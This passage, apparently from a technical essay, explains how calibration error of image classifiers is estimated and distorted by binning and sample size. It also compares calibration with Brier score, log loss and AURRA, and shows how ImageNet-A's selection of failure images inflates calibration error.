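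For a miscalibrated classifier, the noise adds to the squared gap between accuracy and confidence. If a bin holds m images with true accuracy q and confidence c, the average squared gap is (q − c)² + q(1 − q) / m. With q = 0.5 and 100 images per bin, a true error of 0.05 is measured as about √(0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.071, and a true error of 0.20 as about 0.206. The noise adds 0.05 to the error of a perfect classifier but only 0.006 to a true error of 0.20, so good classifiers look closer to bad ones than they are.

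We can use the same arithmetic to judge roughly when published figures need correcting. The AugMix paper used bins of 100 images to measure an error of 13.9% for Mixup on clean CIFAR-10 images. Those networks were right on about 95% of the images, so the noise floor is at most about 2.2%, and removing it would only lower the error to 13.7%. Removing the same floor from a measured error of 3% would leave about 2.0%.

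Noise may also account for part of the increase that Kumar and colleagues found with VGG16. With 25,000 images, the noise floor is at most 0.012 for 15 bins but could be as high as 0.032 for 100 bins, and they don't mention subtracting it in their account of the experiment. Noise doesn't affect their inequality, because it concerns unlimited data.

### Finding the right number of bins

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, studied both distortions together by simulating classifiers whose true l2 calibration error they could calculate. In some of their simulations, the share of right predictions at confidence c is a power of c, such as c². A simple case can be worked out by hand. Let the confidences be spread evenly from 0 to 1, and let the share of right predictions at confidence c be c². The classifier is overconfident at every level in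 between, and its true l2 calibration error is the square root of 1/30, or 0.183. The table shows roughly what the plug-in estimate would be (more exactly, the root of its average square):

| Number of bins | Unlimited images | 5,000 images | 200 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.169 |
| 3 | 0.175 | 0.175 | 0.180 |
| 10 | 0.182 | 0.183 | 0.199 |
| 50 | 0.183 | 0.186 | 0.258 |

The best choice is three or four bins with 200 images and about ten with 5,000. In this example, the gap changes smoothly with confidence, so a few bins capture most of the error, and when the test set is small, too many bins distort the estimate far more than too few.

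Roelofs and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations based on a real network, a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. For each size of test set, one number of bins gave the smallest average error in the estimate, and that number grew with the test set. The best number also depends on the type of bins, the distribution of confidences and the true relationship between confidence and accuracy, which is what the calculation is meant to estimate. The usual 15 bins are a convention with no special justification.

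Error bars don't capture systematic error. Researchers can estimate the random scatter of a measurement by resampling the test images, as Kumar and colleagues did for VGG16. But a systematic error shifts all the resampled values in the same direction, so it doesn't show up in their spread. An estimate can therefore have a narrow confidence interval around the wrong value.

### Subtracting the noise

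Since the size of the noise is known approximately, it can be subtracted. Kumar and colleagues take the following debiased estimate of the squared error from meteorology:

Σ_b (n_b / n) × [ (acc_b − conf_b)² − acc_b(1 − acc_b) / (n_b − 1) ].

The first term in the brackets is the squared gap from the plug-in estimate. The second estimates how large the squared gap would be from chance alone. It divides by n_b − 1 instead of n_b because the observed accuracy varies around the true one, which makes acc_b(1 − acc_b) slightly too small on average. The formula therefore needs at least two predictions in every bin.

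If a bin holds 100 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.60 and 55 of them are right, the gap is 0.05 and its square is 0.0025. The correction is 0.55 × 0.45 / 99, which is also 0.0025, so the corrected squared gap is zero. A calibrated classifier would often get five fewer predictions right than the expected 60, so this bin alone is not evidence of overconfidence.

The correction makes less difference when the gaps are large. In the earlier five-bin example, with 200 predictions per bin, the average squared gap was 0.00836. Subtracting the average correction of 0.00099 gives a debiased estimate of 0.00737. The l2 calibration error, which is the square root, falls from 0.091 to 0.086.

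The first of those five bins had a gap of only 0.02, so its squared gap is 0.0004. Subtracting the correction of 0.0010 makes its contribution negative, which is intended. Chance makes the measured gap larger than the true one in some bins and smaller in others, and these errors can balance only if the estimate includes both. Replacing each negative bin with zero would put part of the noise back.

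The total can also be negative, and often is for a well-calibrated classifier, because an estimate that is right on average must sometimes fall below zero if the true value is zero. A negative total has no real square root, so the l2 calibration error can't be reported in the usual form. It is most informative to report the squared estimate with its sign and a confidence interval. Anyone who needs the root can report zero and note that the test set was too small to detect any miscalibration in those bins, which is a weaker claim than perfect calibration. When averaging over several runs or parts of a test set, it is better to average the squared estimates first and only then replace a negative result with zero.

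The formula works for squared gaps, so it suits the l2 version. For the ECE, Kumar and colleagues propose a heuristic correction that worked well in their experiments, but they leave open whether it has any guarantee.

### How many images the estimates need

With many bins, the plug-in estimate needs many more images than the debiased one. Each bin adds noise of about acc_b(1 − acc_b) / n to the plug-in estimate of the squared error, where n is the size of the whole test set. This noise is positive on average, so its total grows roughly in proportion to the number of bins. With 100 bins and accuracies near 0.5, the total is 100 × 0.25 / n = 25 / n. If the true error is 0.05, its square is 0.0025, and it takes 20,000 images to reduce the noise to half of that. With 25 bins, it takes 5,000.

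The debiased estimate subtracts the average noise from each bin, and the remaining errors are sometimes positive and sometimes negative. Because they are nearly independent, they partly cancel when added up, so their sum grows with the square root of B. With the same 100 bins, the remainder is typically about 3.5 / n, a seventh of the plug-in estimate's 25 / n. (Both estimates also have some random error that doesn't depend on the number of bins.)

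Kumar and colleagues prove two theorems about how many images are needed to estimate the squared error to within half of its true value. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number is proportional to B divided by the squared error for the plug-in estimate, and to √B divided by the squared error for the debiased estimate. Quadrupling the number of bins therefore quadruples the images needed for the plug-in estimate but only doubles those needed for the debiased one. The theorems apply when no bin is much emptier than the others, a condition that equal-count bins roughly meet and equal-width bins usually don't.

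On CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues calculated the calibration error on 7,000 images, then repeatedly drew smaller samples from them and checked how close each estimate came to the full result. They measured every class separately, with 10 or 100 bins per class. The debiased estimate was closer, especially when the samples were small or there were 100 bins.

Debiasing does not remove the cancellation inside bins. The debiased formula estimates the binned error more accurately, but the binned error is still at most the true one. In the example with c², subtracting the noise would leave about 0.182 on average with ten bins, whether there were 200 images or 5,000. In Kumar and colleagues' construction, it would leave about zero, however many images there were. Debiasing does make finer bins practical, and finer bins lose less of the error to cancellation. Kumar and colleagues eliminate the cancellation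 by changing the classifier so that it outputs only a limited number of different confidences. Each confidence then has its own bin, but the predictions are less detailed.

Small calibration errors are hard to detect even with a good estimate. Roelofs and colleagues simulated a test for miscalibration that wrongly flags a calibrated classifier 5% of the time. The test needed more than 10,000 images to detect an l2 calibration error of 2%. With fewer than 500 images, it reliably detected only errors above 10%. The researchers also found that with 5,000 images, the usual estimate from 15 equal-width bins can be 2% for a perfectly calibrated classifier, so a reported error of 2% on a test set of that size is compatible with no miscalibration.

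### When the estimate changes the winner

These distortions can affect comparisons between classifiers because they don't shift every classifier's error by the same amount. The noise and the cancellation both depend on how the confidences are distributed. Recalibration changes that distribution, so the distortion can differ between two recalibration methods applied to the same network.

When Nixon and colleagues compared eight recalibration methods, the ranking depended on the type of bin and on the choice between l1 and l2. With equal-width bins, a method that recalibrates with a small neural network ranked seventh under l1 and fourth under l2. The largest change in rank occurred with a variant of the measure that calculates the error separately for each class. With this variant and equal-width bins, a form of histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in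 its bin) ranked first under l1 and last under l2. These are only ranks, so some of the methods may have differed by less than the noise.

Roelofs and colleagues did a similar test with ten trained networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. For each network, they checked which of three recalibration methods gave the lowest l2 calibration error: histogram binning, temperature scaling or isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function. They measured the error with the usual estimate, which uses 15 equal-width bins, and with their own, called the monotonic sweep. The best method differed between the two estimates for three of the ten networks. The test sets had 10,000 or 25,000 images, so the problem was not limited to tiny samples. In random samples of a tenth of the data, the best method differed in 22% of cases.

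The monotonic sweep chooses the number of bins automatically. It starts with two bins and keeps adding more until one bin has lower accuracy than the next bin down in confidence, then goes back to the previous number of bins. The idea is that a classifier should be right more often when it is more confident, so a dip between neighbouring bins is probably noise.

The disagreement over three networks can't be settled, because nobody knows the true error of a real network. The evidence for the sweep comes from simulations. With equal-count bins, its average systematic error was about 31% smaller than that of the debiased estimate with 15 bins, and its advantage was largest on small test sets. But accuracy rose with confidence in all the simulated classifiers, as the sweep assumes, so the comparison somewhat favours it. Roelofs and colleagues warn that this assumption may fail under distribution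 shift. The simulations more strongly support their finding that equal-count bins cause less systematic error than equal-width bins, because this held with and without the sweep.

### Measuring without bins

A newer approach avoids bins by measuring how much recalibration would improve the classifier's predictions. Suppose the classifier gives 80% confidence to a group of images and is right on 60% of them. Each prediction's score is the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. The average score is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28. Changing the confidence to 60% lowers it to 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. The improvement is 0.04, which is the square of the gap between confidence and accuracy. In general, the squared l2 calibration error equals the largest improvement in the average score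 that recalibration could bring.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) use this relationship to estimate the error. They split the test set into five parts, fit a recalibration function on four of them and measure the improvement on the fifth. They repeat this for each part and average the results. Their recalibration function starts with temperature scaling and then uses decision trees to correct the remaining miscalibration.

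The improvement is measured on different images from those used to fit the function, so the function cannot gain from fitting noise in the measurement images. If it changes the 80% in the example to 65% instead of 60%, the average improvement is 0.04 − 0.05² = 0.0375. Any error in the function lowers the average improvement in this way, so on average the estimate is at most the true squared error. The binned plug-in estimate has no such guarantee, because it uses the same labels to find the gaps and to measure them. V-ECE can also be negative, in which case Berta and colleagues replace the final average with zero. This raises the average result, so the guarantee applies only to the estimate before the replacement.

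"V-ECE" uses the name "L2 calibration error" for a different quantity, the average unsquared distance between the predicted and true probabilities. For a single probability, such as the confidence in the top prediction, this is the same as the ECE. The l2 calibration error as defined here is the square root of what "V-ECE" calls the squared error.

Berta and colleagues tested their method on the predictions of 176 real two-class classifiers. They generated new labels from a known relationship between prediction and outcome, so they knew the true calibration error. V-ECE was the most accurate estimator of the squared error, tied with one of its own variants and ahead of the debiased estimate. But its median result was only 37% of the true squared error, or about 61% of the l2 calibration error after taking square roots. For the ECE, the median was 84% of the true value. The ECE version does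 better because it depends only on whether the fitted function gets the direction of each gap right, while the squared version also depends on the size.

These classifiers worked on tabular data, not images, and many were already well calibrated, which is the hardest case to measure, so the 61% figure may not carry over to a badly calibrated image classifier. Still, a low V-ECE on a small test set is not proof of good calibration, because the method errs on the low side by design. Its advantages are that it needs no bins and that the same fitted function can divide the ECE into overconfident and underconfident parts.

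### Guaranteeing that the error is small

Showing that a classifier is safe to rely on requires an upper limit on its calibration error. *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2025) provides such limits for the l1 error of two-class classifiers. An image classifier's top prediction is also either right or wrong, so the same reasoning should apply to it, although the paper doesn't test this.

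An upper limit on the calibration error requires an assumption about how accuracy varies with confidence. Ciosek and colleagues cite a proof that assuming continuity is not enough, since for some continuous relationships every possible estimate stays wrong by a fixed amount, however much data there is. They propose two ways to solve this problem.

One option is to assume that the relationship between confidence and accuracy has bounded variation, meaning that its rises and falls add up to no more than a known number. If accuracy never falls as confidence rises, the total is at most 1. This is plausible for a trained classifier, but no finite test set can confirm it.

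The other way is to make the relationship smooth by adding a small random amount to each of the classifier's outputs. This requires no assumptions about the original classifier, but the guarantee covers only the version with the random changes, so the owner has to use that version. In three tasks, one of them on CIFAR images, classifiers with random changes of around 0.016 ranked positive and negative examples almost as well as before.

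Either way, the method first estimates the relationship between confidence and accuracy from one part of the data. It then measures the average distance between that estimate and the confidences on another part, and adds allowances for errors in both steps. In four simulated examples, the guaranteed limits kept improving with more data. The ordinary ECE did very well on three of them, but on the fourth its error stayed large no matter how much data it had.

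They improve slowly, though. In theory, halving the remaining uncertainty takes eight times as much data with the random changes and sixteen times as much under bounded variation. Ciosek and colleagues needed about ten million labelled examples to determine the l1 error to within about 0.02, while ImageNet's validation set has 50,000 images and CIFAR-10's test set 10,000. The limit also becomes much looser when converted to l2. Since the squared l2 error is at most the l1 error, an l1 error below 0.02 only guarantees an l2 error below √0.02, or about 0.14.

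## How calibration error relates to accuracy and other scores of confidence

The l2 calibration error measures how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. People also want a classifier to be right often, which accuracy measures, and to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, so that they know which labels to check.

Suppose two classifiers are each right on 80% of their images. The first gives every image 80% confidence. The second gives half the images 95% confidence and is right on 95% of them, and gives the other half 65% confidence and is right on 65%. Both have the same accuracy and a calibration error of zero, but only the second classifier's confidence can be used to tell which images it is more likely to get wrong.

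Several other scores combine these properties. The Brier score is the most closely related to the l2 calibration error, because it includes the square of that error as one of its terms.

### Splitting the Brier score

For the top prediction, the Brier score is the same average squared difference as in the method without bins. In symbols, it is the average of (C − R)², where C is the confidence and R is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Take all the images that receive confidence c, and let q be the share of right predictions among them. Their average score is

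q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = (q − c)² + q(1 − q).

Both sides multiply out to q − 2qc + c². Averaging over all the confidence levels gives

Brier score = (l2 calibration error)² + average of q(1 − q).

The second term is called refinement. Hendrycks and colleagues give this formula in the appendix of the AugMix paper and cite Nguyen and O'Connor for it, but the idea is older. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) traces the two-part split to Sanders in 1963, ten years before Murphy's three-term version.

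A low refinement term is good, despite the name. It is zero if the predictions at each confidence level are all correct or all wrong, and it reaches its maximum of 0.25 if half of them are correct at every level. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) describes refinement as the lowest possible score for a given grouping of the forecasts. For a classifier, it is the Brier score that remains after perfect recalibration.

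A classifier can therefore have the better calibration and still have the worse Brier score. Suppose model A always gives 70% confidence and is right 80% of the time, while model B always gives 79% and is right 75% of the time:

| Model | Confidence | Share right | l2 calibration error | Squared error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.1600 | 0.170 |
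| B | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.0016 | 0.1875 | 0.189 |

Model A's calibration problem is easy to fix. Raising its confidence from 70% to 80% lowers its Brier score to 0.160. The same kind of correction lowers Model B's score only to 0.1875, because B makes more mistakes and its confidence doesn't distinguish them from its correct predictions.

Whether A is also the better model to use depends on the losses assigned to wrong labels and to asking a person. Under the earlier rule, a wrong label has a loss of 1, asking a person has a loss of 1 − t, and the machine's label is accepted if its confidence is above t. If t is below 0.70, both models' labels are accepted, and the average loss is 0.20 for A and 0.25 for B. But at t = 0.72, B does better because A is underconfident. All of A's images go to a person, for a loss of 0.28, while B's labels are still accepted, for an average loss of 0.25.

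If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, images with confidence c and a share q of right predictions have an average cost of

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)² / 2 = ½ × [(Brier score) + (1 − q)].

The first term on the left comes from the thresholds below c, where the label is accepted, and the second comes from those above c. Averaged over all images, the expected cost is half the sum of the Brier score and the error rate. This is 0.185 for A and 0.220 for B, so A is the better choice for someone who doesn't know the costs in advance.

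### What refinement contains

Murphy's version of the split separates refinement into two further parts. If a is the overall accuracy, then

average of q(1 − q) = a(1 − a) − variance of q across the images.

The first part, a(1 − a), depends only on accuracy. The variance is large if the classifier is right much more often at some confidence levels than at others. For the two classifiers at the start of this section, a(1 − a) is 0.16. The one with constant confidence has zero variance, so its Brier score is 0.16. The other has a variance of 0.15² = 0.0225, which lowers its score to 0.1375.

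Some of the refinement term comes from the images, not the classifier. *Diagnostic Uncertainty Calibration* (Mimori, Sasada and colleagues, 2021) separates grouping loss, which comes from giving unlike cases the same probabilities, from irreducible loss, which even the best possible predictions would have. In the earlier example, 200 images had 60% confidence, and 90% of the "cat" labels and 30% of the "dog" labels were right. Refinement there is 0.24. Giving each label its own confidence would lower it to 0.15, so at least 0.09 of it is grouping loss.

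The irreducible part matters most in medicine, where experts often disagree about the same image. Mimori and colleagues show how to estimate the distance between a model's probabilities and the best possible ones, but their method needs at least two expert labels for every image. With one label per image, a high refinement term could come from a poor classifier or from ambiguous images.

### Why the squared version fits

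The average of |C − R|, the obvious candidate for a similar score that includes the ECE (the l1 version), rewards overconfidence. If a classifier is right on 70% of a group of images, a confidence of 70% gives an average of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, while a confidence of 100% gives a better score of 0.30.

A score is proper if reporting the true probability always gives the best average result, and strictly proper if no other probability does equally well. The Brier score is strictly proper because (q − c)² is zero only when c equals q. The average absolute difference is not proper.

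Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove a more general result about calibration errors that raise the gap to the power of 1, 2, 3 and so on. Among these, only the squared calibration error is the calibration part of a Bregman divergence, a broad family of measures that includes the Brier score. This is a good reason to report the l2 version next to a Brier score. The ECE can still measure the gaps, but subtracting it from a Brier score doesn't separate out the part due to miscalibration.

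### How guessing gets a good Brier score

The top-prediction Brier score has a serious flaw when accuracy is low, because a classifier that guesses at random can score almost perfectly. Suppose a classifier gives each of 200 equally common classes a probability of 1/200 and picks one at random. Its confidence is always 0.005, and it is right 0.5% of the time, so its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score is 0.005 × 0.995, or about 0.005, where a perfect score is 0.

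A model that always gives 28% confidence and is right 28% of the time also has a calibration error of zero, but its Brier score is 0.28 × 0.72 = 0.20. That is much worse than the Brier score for guessing, even though the model is right 56 times as often.

The top-prediction score only measures how well the confidence predicts whether the label is right, which is very easy to predict when a classifier is nearly always wrong. A calibrated model with constant confidence q has accuracy q and a score of q(1 − q), so its score gets worse as its accuracy improves from 0 to 50%.

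The full Brier score avoids this by comparing the probabilities of all the classes with the true class:

full Brier score = average of Σ_k (p_k − y_k)².

Here p_k is the probability of class k, and y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. For the guesser, the true class contributes 0.995² = 0.990 and the other 199 contribute 199 × 0.005² = 0.005, for a total of 0.995.

Suppose the 28% model spreads the remaining 72% of its probability evenly over the other 199 classes, about 0.0036 each. When the model is right, its score is 0.72² plus a small amount for the other classes, or 0.521. When it is wrong, its score is 0.28² for the predicted class, 0.9964² for the true class and a small amount for the rest, or 1.074. The average is 0.28 × 0.521 + 0.72 × 1.074 = 0.919, so the 28% model now does better than the guesser, as it should.

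Chidambaram and Ge show that even a classifier that is always wrong can do well on the top-prediction score, as long as its confidence is barely above one divided by the number of classes. With 200 classes and a confidence of 0.006, for example, the three classifiers compare as follows:

| Classifier | Accuracy | l2 calibration error | Top-prediction Brier score | Full Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
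| Uniform guessing | 0.5% | 0 | 0.005 | 0.995 |
| Constant 28% confidence | 28% | 0 | 0.20 | 0.919 |
| Always wrong | 0% | 0.006 | 0.00004 | 0.995 |

Adding the error rate to the top-prediction score also puts the 28% model back ahead of guessing. By the cost formula above, the model costs an average of 0.46 units per image, while guessing costs 0.50, the same as always asking a person.

Papers use the name "Brier score" for both versions. According to Mimori and colleagues, Brier's original 1950 score was the full one, but they follow a later convention and use his name for the two-class version. With two classes, the full score is twice the top-prediction score because the same squared difference appears once for each class. The full score can therefore be as high as 2.

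The full Brier score also splits into calibration and refinement, but its calibration part requires all the probabilities to be right together, which is very hard to check with many classes. Chidambaram and Ge prove that the squared l2 calibration error of the top prediction is never larger than this part. Subtracting this squared error from the full Brier score leaves refinement plus any miscalibration that the top prediction doesn't reveal. They recommend reporting both numbers.

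### Near-perfect calibration with one number

Their main example shows how misleading it can be to report only accuracy and calibration error. Chidambaram and Ge took a vision transformer, a widely used type of image classifier, and replaced its confidence on every image with the same number, its average accuracy on 10,000 of ImageNet's validation images. The predicted classes stayed the same. They then tested it on the other 40,000 images:

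| Version of the model | Accuracy | ECE (l1, 15 bins) | Full Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 9.42% | 0.227 | 0.65 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.1% | 2.59% | 0.220 | 0.57 |
| Same confidence for every image | 85.1% | 0.18% | 0.275 | 1.45 |

The version with constant confidence is the best of the three by accuracy and ECE. It would also be the best by l2 calibration error, because a model with a single confidence level has only one gap, so its l1 and l2 errors are equal. But its confidence no longer shows which predictions are likely to be wrong, and its Brier score and log loss (explained below) are the worst in the table.

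Nobody would use this method in practice, but a less obvious method could have some of the same effect. Chidambaram and Ge list several influential papers that report little besides accuracy and ECE, including a 2019 study of Mixup by Thulasidasan and colleagues. They argue that researchers need a score such as the full Brier score to show that a new recalibration method hasn't lowered the calibration error by discarding information. They don't dispute the findings of the papers they list, many of which later work has confirmed.

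### Answering only when confident

Another way to detect a useless constant confidence is to test how well the confidences separate right predictions from wrong ones. In the ImageNet-A paper, Hendrycks and colleagues do this with the response rate accuracy curve. The response rate is the share of images the classifier answers, starting with those it is most confident about. At a response rate of 10%, the curve shows the accuracy on the most confident tenth of the images, and at 100% it shows the ordinary accuracy.

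The area under this curve is called the AURRA. It is the average accuracy over all response rates, so higher is better. Take five photographs with confidences of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and suppose that only the least confident prediction is wrong. As the classifier answers one more photograph at a time, its accuracy is 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0.8, which averages 0.96. If only the most confident prediction is wrong, the accuracies are 0, 0.5, 0.67, 0.75 and 0.8, and the average is 0.54. The ordinary accuracy is 80% in both cases. (With so few images, this average is only a rough version of the area.)

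The AURRA depends on the order of the confidences, not their values. A change that keeps this order leaves the same images in the most confident 10%, the most confident 20% and so on, so the curve and the area under it stay the same. The calibration error can change a lot. Replacing every confidence c with 0.9 + 0.1c would squeeze them all between 0.9 and 1. In the earlier example with five bins, this would raise the l2 calibration error from 0.091 to 0.42 without changing the AURRA.

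*From Uncertainty to Precision* (2024) makes the same point about other common measures for two-class problems, including the AUC. Applied to confidence, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one. If the confidences rank correct predictions above incorrect ones, the AUC can't detect miscalibration either.

The next table compares four classifiers that are all right on 80% of a large set of images. The last three are right on 95% of one half and 65% of the other, and differ only in their confidences:

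| Confidence on the two halves | Share right | l2 calibration error | Top-prediction Brier score | AURRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.80 | 80% and 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 and 0.65 | 95% and 65% | 0 | 0.138 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 and 0.90 | 95% and 65% | 0.18 | 0.170 | 0.90 |
| 0.65 and 0.95 | 95% and 65% | 0.30 | 0.228 | 0.70 |

The classifier in the third row is overconfident on both halves, but its AURRA is as good as that of the calibrated classifier above it. In the last row, the less accurate half has the higher confidence, which makes the AURRA worse than with constant confidence. Refinement is still 0.1375, because recalibration could swap the two confidences back. Refinement measures how well the confidences separate the images into groups with different accuracies, regardless of which group has the higher confidence.

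The AURRA is the more useful measure when people can check only a fixed number of images. If a clinic's staff have time to check a fifth of the images, they can check the fifth with the lowest confidence, so only the order of the confidences matters. But if they have to decide whether a particular label is safe enough to accept, they need to know how likely it is to be right, which the AURRA doesn't measure.

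A high AURRA can also come from accuracy alone. A classifier with the same confidence on every image has an AURRA equal to its accuracy, if ties are broken at random. A classifier with accuracy a gets the highest possible AURRA when it is more confident in every right prediction than in any wrong one. The curve then stays at 1 until the response rate reaches a, and equals a divided by the response rate after that, so the area is a − a ln a. This is 0.98 for an accuracy of 80% but only about 0.10 for an accuracy of 2%. A very low AURRA on a hard test set therefore doesn't prove that the classifier ranks its predictions badly.

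### Log loss and confident mistakes

The log loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the true class. It is strictly proper, like the Brier score, and neural networks are usually trained to minimise it.

Log loss penalises confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a classifier with two classes picks the wrong one. Raising its confidence from 99% to 99.99% raises the top-prediction Brier score for that image only from 0.98 to almost 1, but doubles the log loss from 4.6 to 9.2. If the true class gets a probability of zero, the log loss is infinite. Chidambaram and Ge got infinite log loss with histogram binning and isotonic regression, because both can give some classes a probability of zero.

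When a classifier's top prediction is wrong, the log loss also depends on the probability the classifier gave the true class. It is higher if that probability was 0.3% than if it was 30%, a difference that doesn't affect the l2 calibration error or the AURRA. The log loss also ranks the earlier examples with 200 classes sensibly, with 5.30 for uniform guessing and 4.40 for the model with 28% confidence, where lower is better.

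The log loss splits into calibration and refinement as well, but it measures the calibration part differently. For a classifier with two classes, the cost of giving confidence c when the true share is q is

q ln(q / c) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q) / (1 − c)).

If the confidence c is 0.59 and the accuracy q is 0.50, miscalibration adds 0.016 to the average log loss. If c is 0.99 and q is 0.90, it adds 0.144, almost nine times as much. The l2 calibration error is the same for both, because the gap is 0.09 each time. The log loss is the better guide if a label with 99% confidence is likely to go unchecked and a mistake would do serious harm.

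Berta, Holzmüller and their co-authors used this split to track a ResNet-18 as it trained on CIFAR-10. The calibration and refinement parts of the log loss reached their lowest values at different times. Developers often stop training when the total loss on held-out images is lowest, but neither part was at its lowest then. Berta and colleagues suggest stopping when the refinement part is lowest and recalibrating afterwards, which gave a lower final loss across several types of network and data.

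A low total score is still weak evidence of good calibration. *All Models Are Miscalibrated, But Some Less So* (2025) points out that complex models can reach a low loss through high accuracy alone, and cites a 2013 result by Merkle and Steyvers that different proper scores can rank the same models differently. For example, suppose one two-class model always gives 99.999% confidence and is right 98% of the time, while another always gives 90% and is right 97% of the time. The first has a better l2 calibration error (0.02 against 0.07) and top-prediction Brier score (0.020 against 0.034), but a worse log loss (0.23 against 0.17) because it assigns 99.999% confidence even to its wrong predictions.

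## What calibration error means on images chosen because classifiers fail

These scores are averages over a test set, so they depend on which images it contains. Researchers usually want a test set to resemble the photographs a classifier will be used on, but ImageNet-A contains only photographs chosen because a pair of classifiers got them wrong. Calibration error on such a set can still be informative, but it has a different meaning from calibration error on ordinary images.

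### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

Hendrycks and colleagues first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so that mistaking one for another would be a glaring error. Mistaking a Persian cat for a candle reveals more about a classifier's faults than mistaking a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They avoided rare classes, classes that overlap (such as pencil cases and pencil sharpeners) and classes that have changed a lot since 2012, such as iPods.

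They then downloaded photographs of these classes from sites including iNaturalist, where people post pictures of wildlife, and Flickr, relying on the labels and tags users had added. ImageNet's own test set was too small because, for some classes, none of its images would have passed the first filter.

The filter consisted of two ResNet-50 networks trained on all 1,000 classes. One was then trained further on the 200 chosen classes, while the other's outputs for the remaining 800 were ignored. The networks classified ten crops of each photograph, and Hendrycks and colleagues removed the photograph if any crop got the right label or if either network gave the right class a probability above 15%.

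The 15% rule removes near misses. Suppose a network assigns a photograph of a Persian cat 45% to lynx and 40% to Persian cat. The rule removes the photograph because 40% is above the limit. If the network instead assigns 45% to lynx and 10% to Persian cat, the photograph stays. The rule limits only the probability of the right class, so confidence in the wrong one can still be as high as 100%.

Some confusions, such as between Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others, so Hendrycks and colleagues kept at most 15 photographs of each. Finally, graduate students memorised the classes and selected images by hand over several months. Basart (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, says they looked for images with a single, recognisable object of the right class.

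For dragonflies, the process started with 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The two networks left 8,925 of them, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and the students picked 80, fewer than one in a thousand of the original photographs. (With at most 15 photographs per confusion, the networks must have mistaken the 1,452 dragonflies for at least 97 different things.)

Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people classify about 90% of the 7,500 photographs in the finished set correctly, although the people they tested were their own graduate students. Most of the photographs are therefore hard for networks but recognizable to people.

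### Keeping only the errors

In their appendix on calibration, Hendrycks and colleagues say that predictions made with 60% confidence should be right 60% of the time. The two networks used to filter ImageNet-A cannot meet this standard on it, however good their confidence estimates are. The filter removed every photograph they classified correctly, so their accuracy is zero at every confidence level.

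Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a pool of 10,000 photographs:

| Confidence | Photographs | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 500 |
| 0.60 | 3,000 | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| 0.30 | 2,000 | 600 | 1,400 |

Now keep only the 3,100 photographs it got wrong. Accuracy is zero in every row, so each gap is as large as the confidence itself, and the l2 calibration error is

√( (500 × 0.90² + 1,200 × 0.60² + 1,400 × 0.30²) / 3,100 ) = 0.56.

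Removing the images that the model classified correctly raises its l2 calibration error from 0 to 0.56, even though the model and its outputs are unchanged. The new error is the root mean squared confidence on the remaining images, and the ECE is their mean confidence, 0.51.

Distortions from binning and sample size can't explain this result. The gaps between confidence and accuracy all have the same sign, so they can't cancel inside a bin. The noise correction in the debiased estimate is zero when a bin's accuracy is zero, so debiasing doesn't change the estimate.

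Scoring forecasts only on cases selected by their outcome can make a bad forecast look better than a good one, a problem statisticians call the forecaster's dilemma. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated a forecast that made the best possible use of the available information and a deliberately bad one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the good forecast had an average error of 0.64 and the bad one 2.51. On only the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast did better, with an average error of 1.16 against 1.35. Similarly, on a set of images that a classifier always gets wrong, it can minimize its calibration error by giving every image the lowest possible confidence.

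A supermarket example in Tichy (2023), *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, is even closer to ImageNet-A. If a store sells none of an item on some day, every forecast above zero was too high, even a perfectly calibrated one. Likewise, any confidence above zero is too high for a prediction that turned out wrong.

Tichy's remedy is to group cases by forecast rather than by outcome. Binning by confidence does this, but it cannot undo the filter that already selected ImageNet-A's photographs by outcome. Selecting by confidence would have left the model calibrated. If someone kept only the 3,000 photographs with 60% confidence from the pool above, the model would still be right on 1,800 of them, or 60%.

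Calibration depends on the population of images, so a model that is calibrated on the whole pool may not be calibrated on the failures picked out of it.

The error on a model's own failures still carries some information. In the pool above, the model is right 69% of the time. Another model with the same accuracy might give every photograph 69% confidence, which is also perfectly calibrated. On its own failures, this second model would have an l2 calibration error of 0.69, while the model with three confidence levels has an error of 0.56 because it makes most of its mistakes at low confidence. Since both models are perfectly calibrated on the full pool, the gap reflects a difference in refinement rather than calibration.

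### When another network chose the images

Almost nobody tests the two filtering networks on ImageNet-A. The filter removes only the photographs that ResNet-50 got right, and any other model's mistakes overlap only partly with ResNet-50's.

Take 1,000 photographs to which some other model gives 80% confidence, and suppose it is calibrated, so it is wrong on 200. Suppose that ResNet-50 is also wrong on 200 of the 1,000, and that the filter keeps those. What happens to the model's calibration depends on how many of them it gets wrong too:

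| The model's errors among the 200 kept photographs | Its accuracy on them | Its confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
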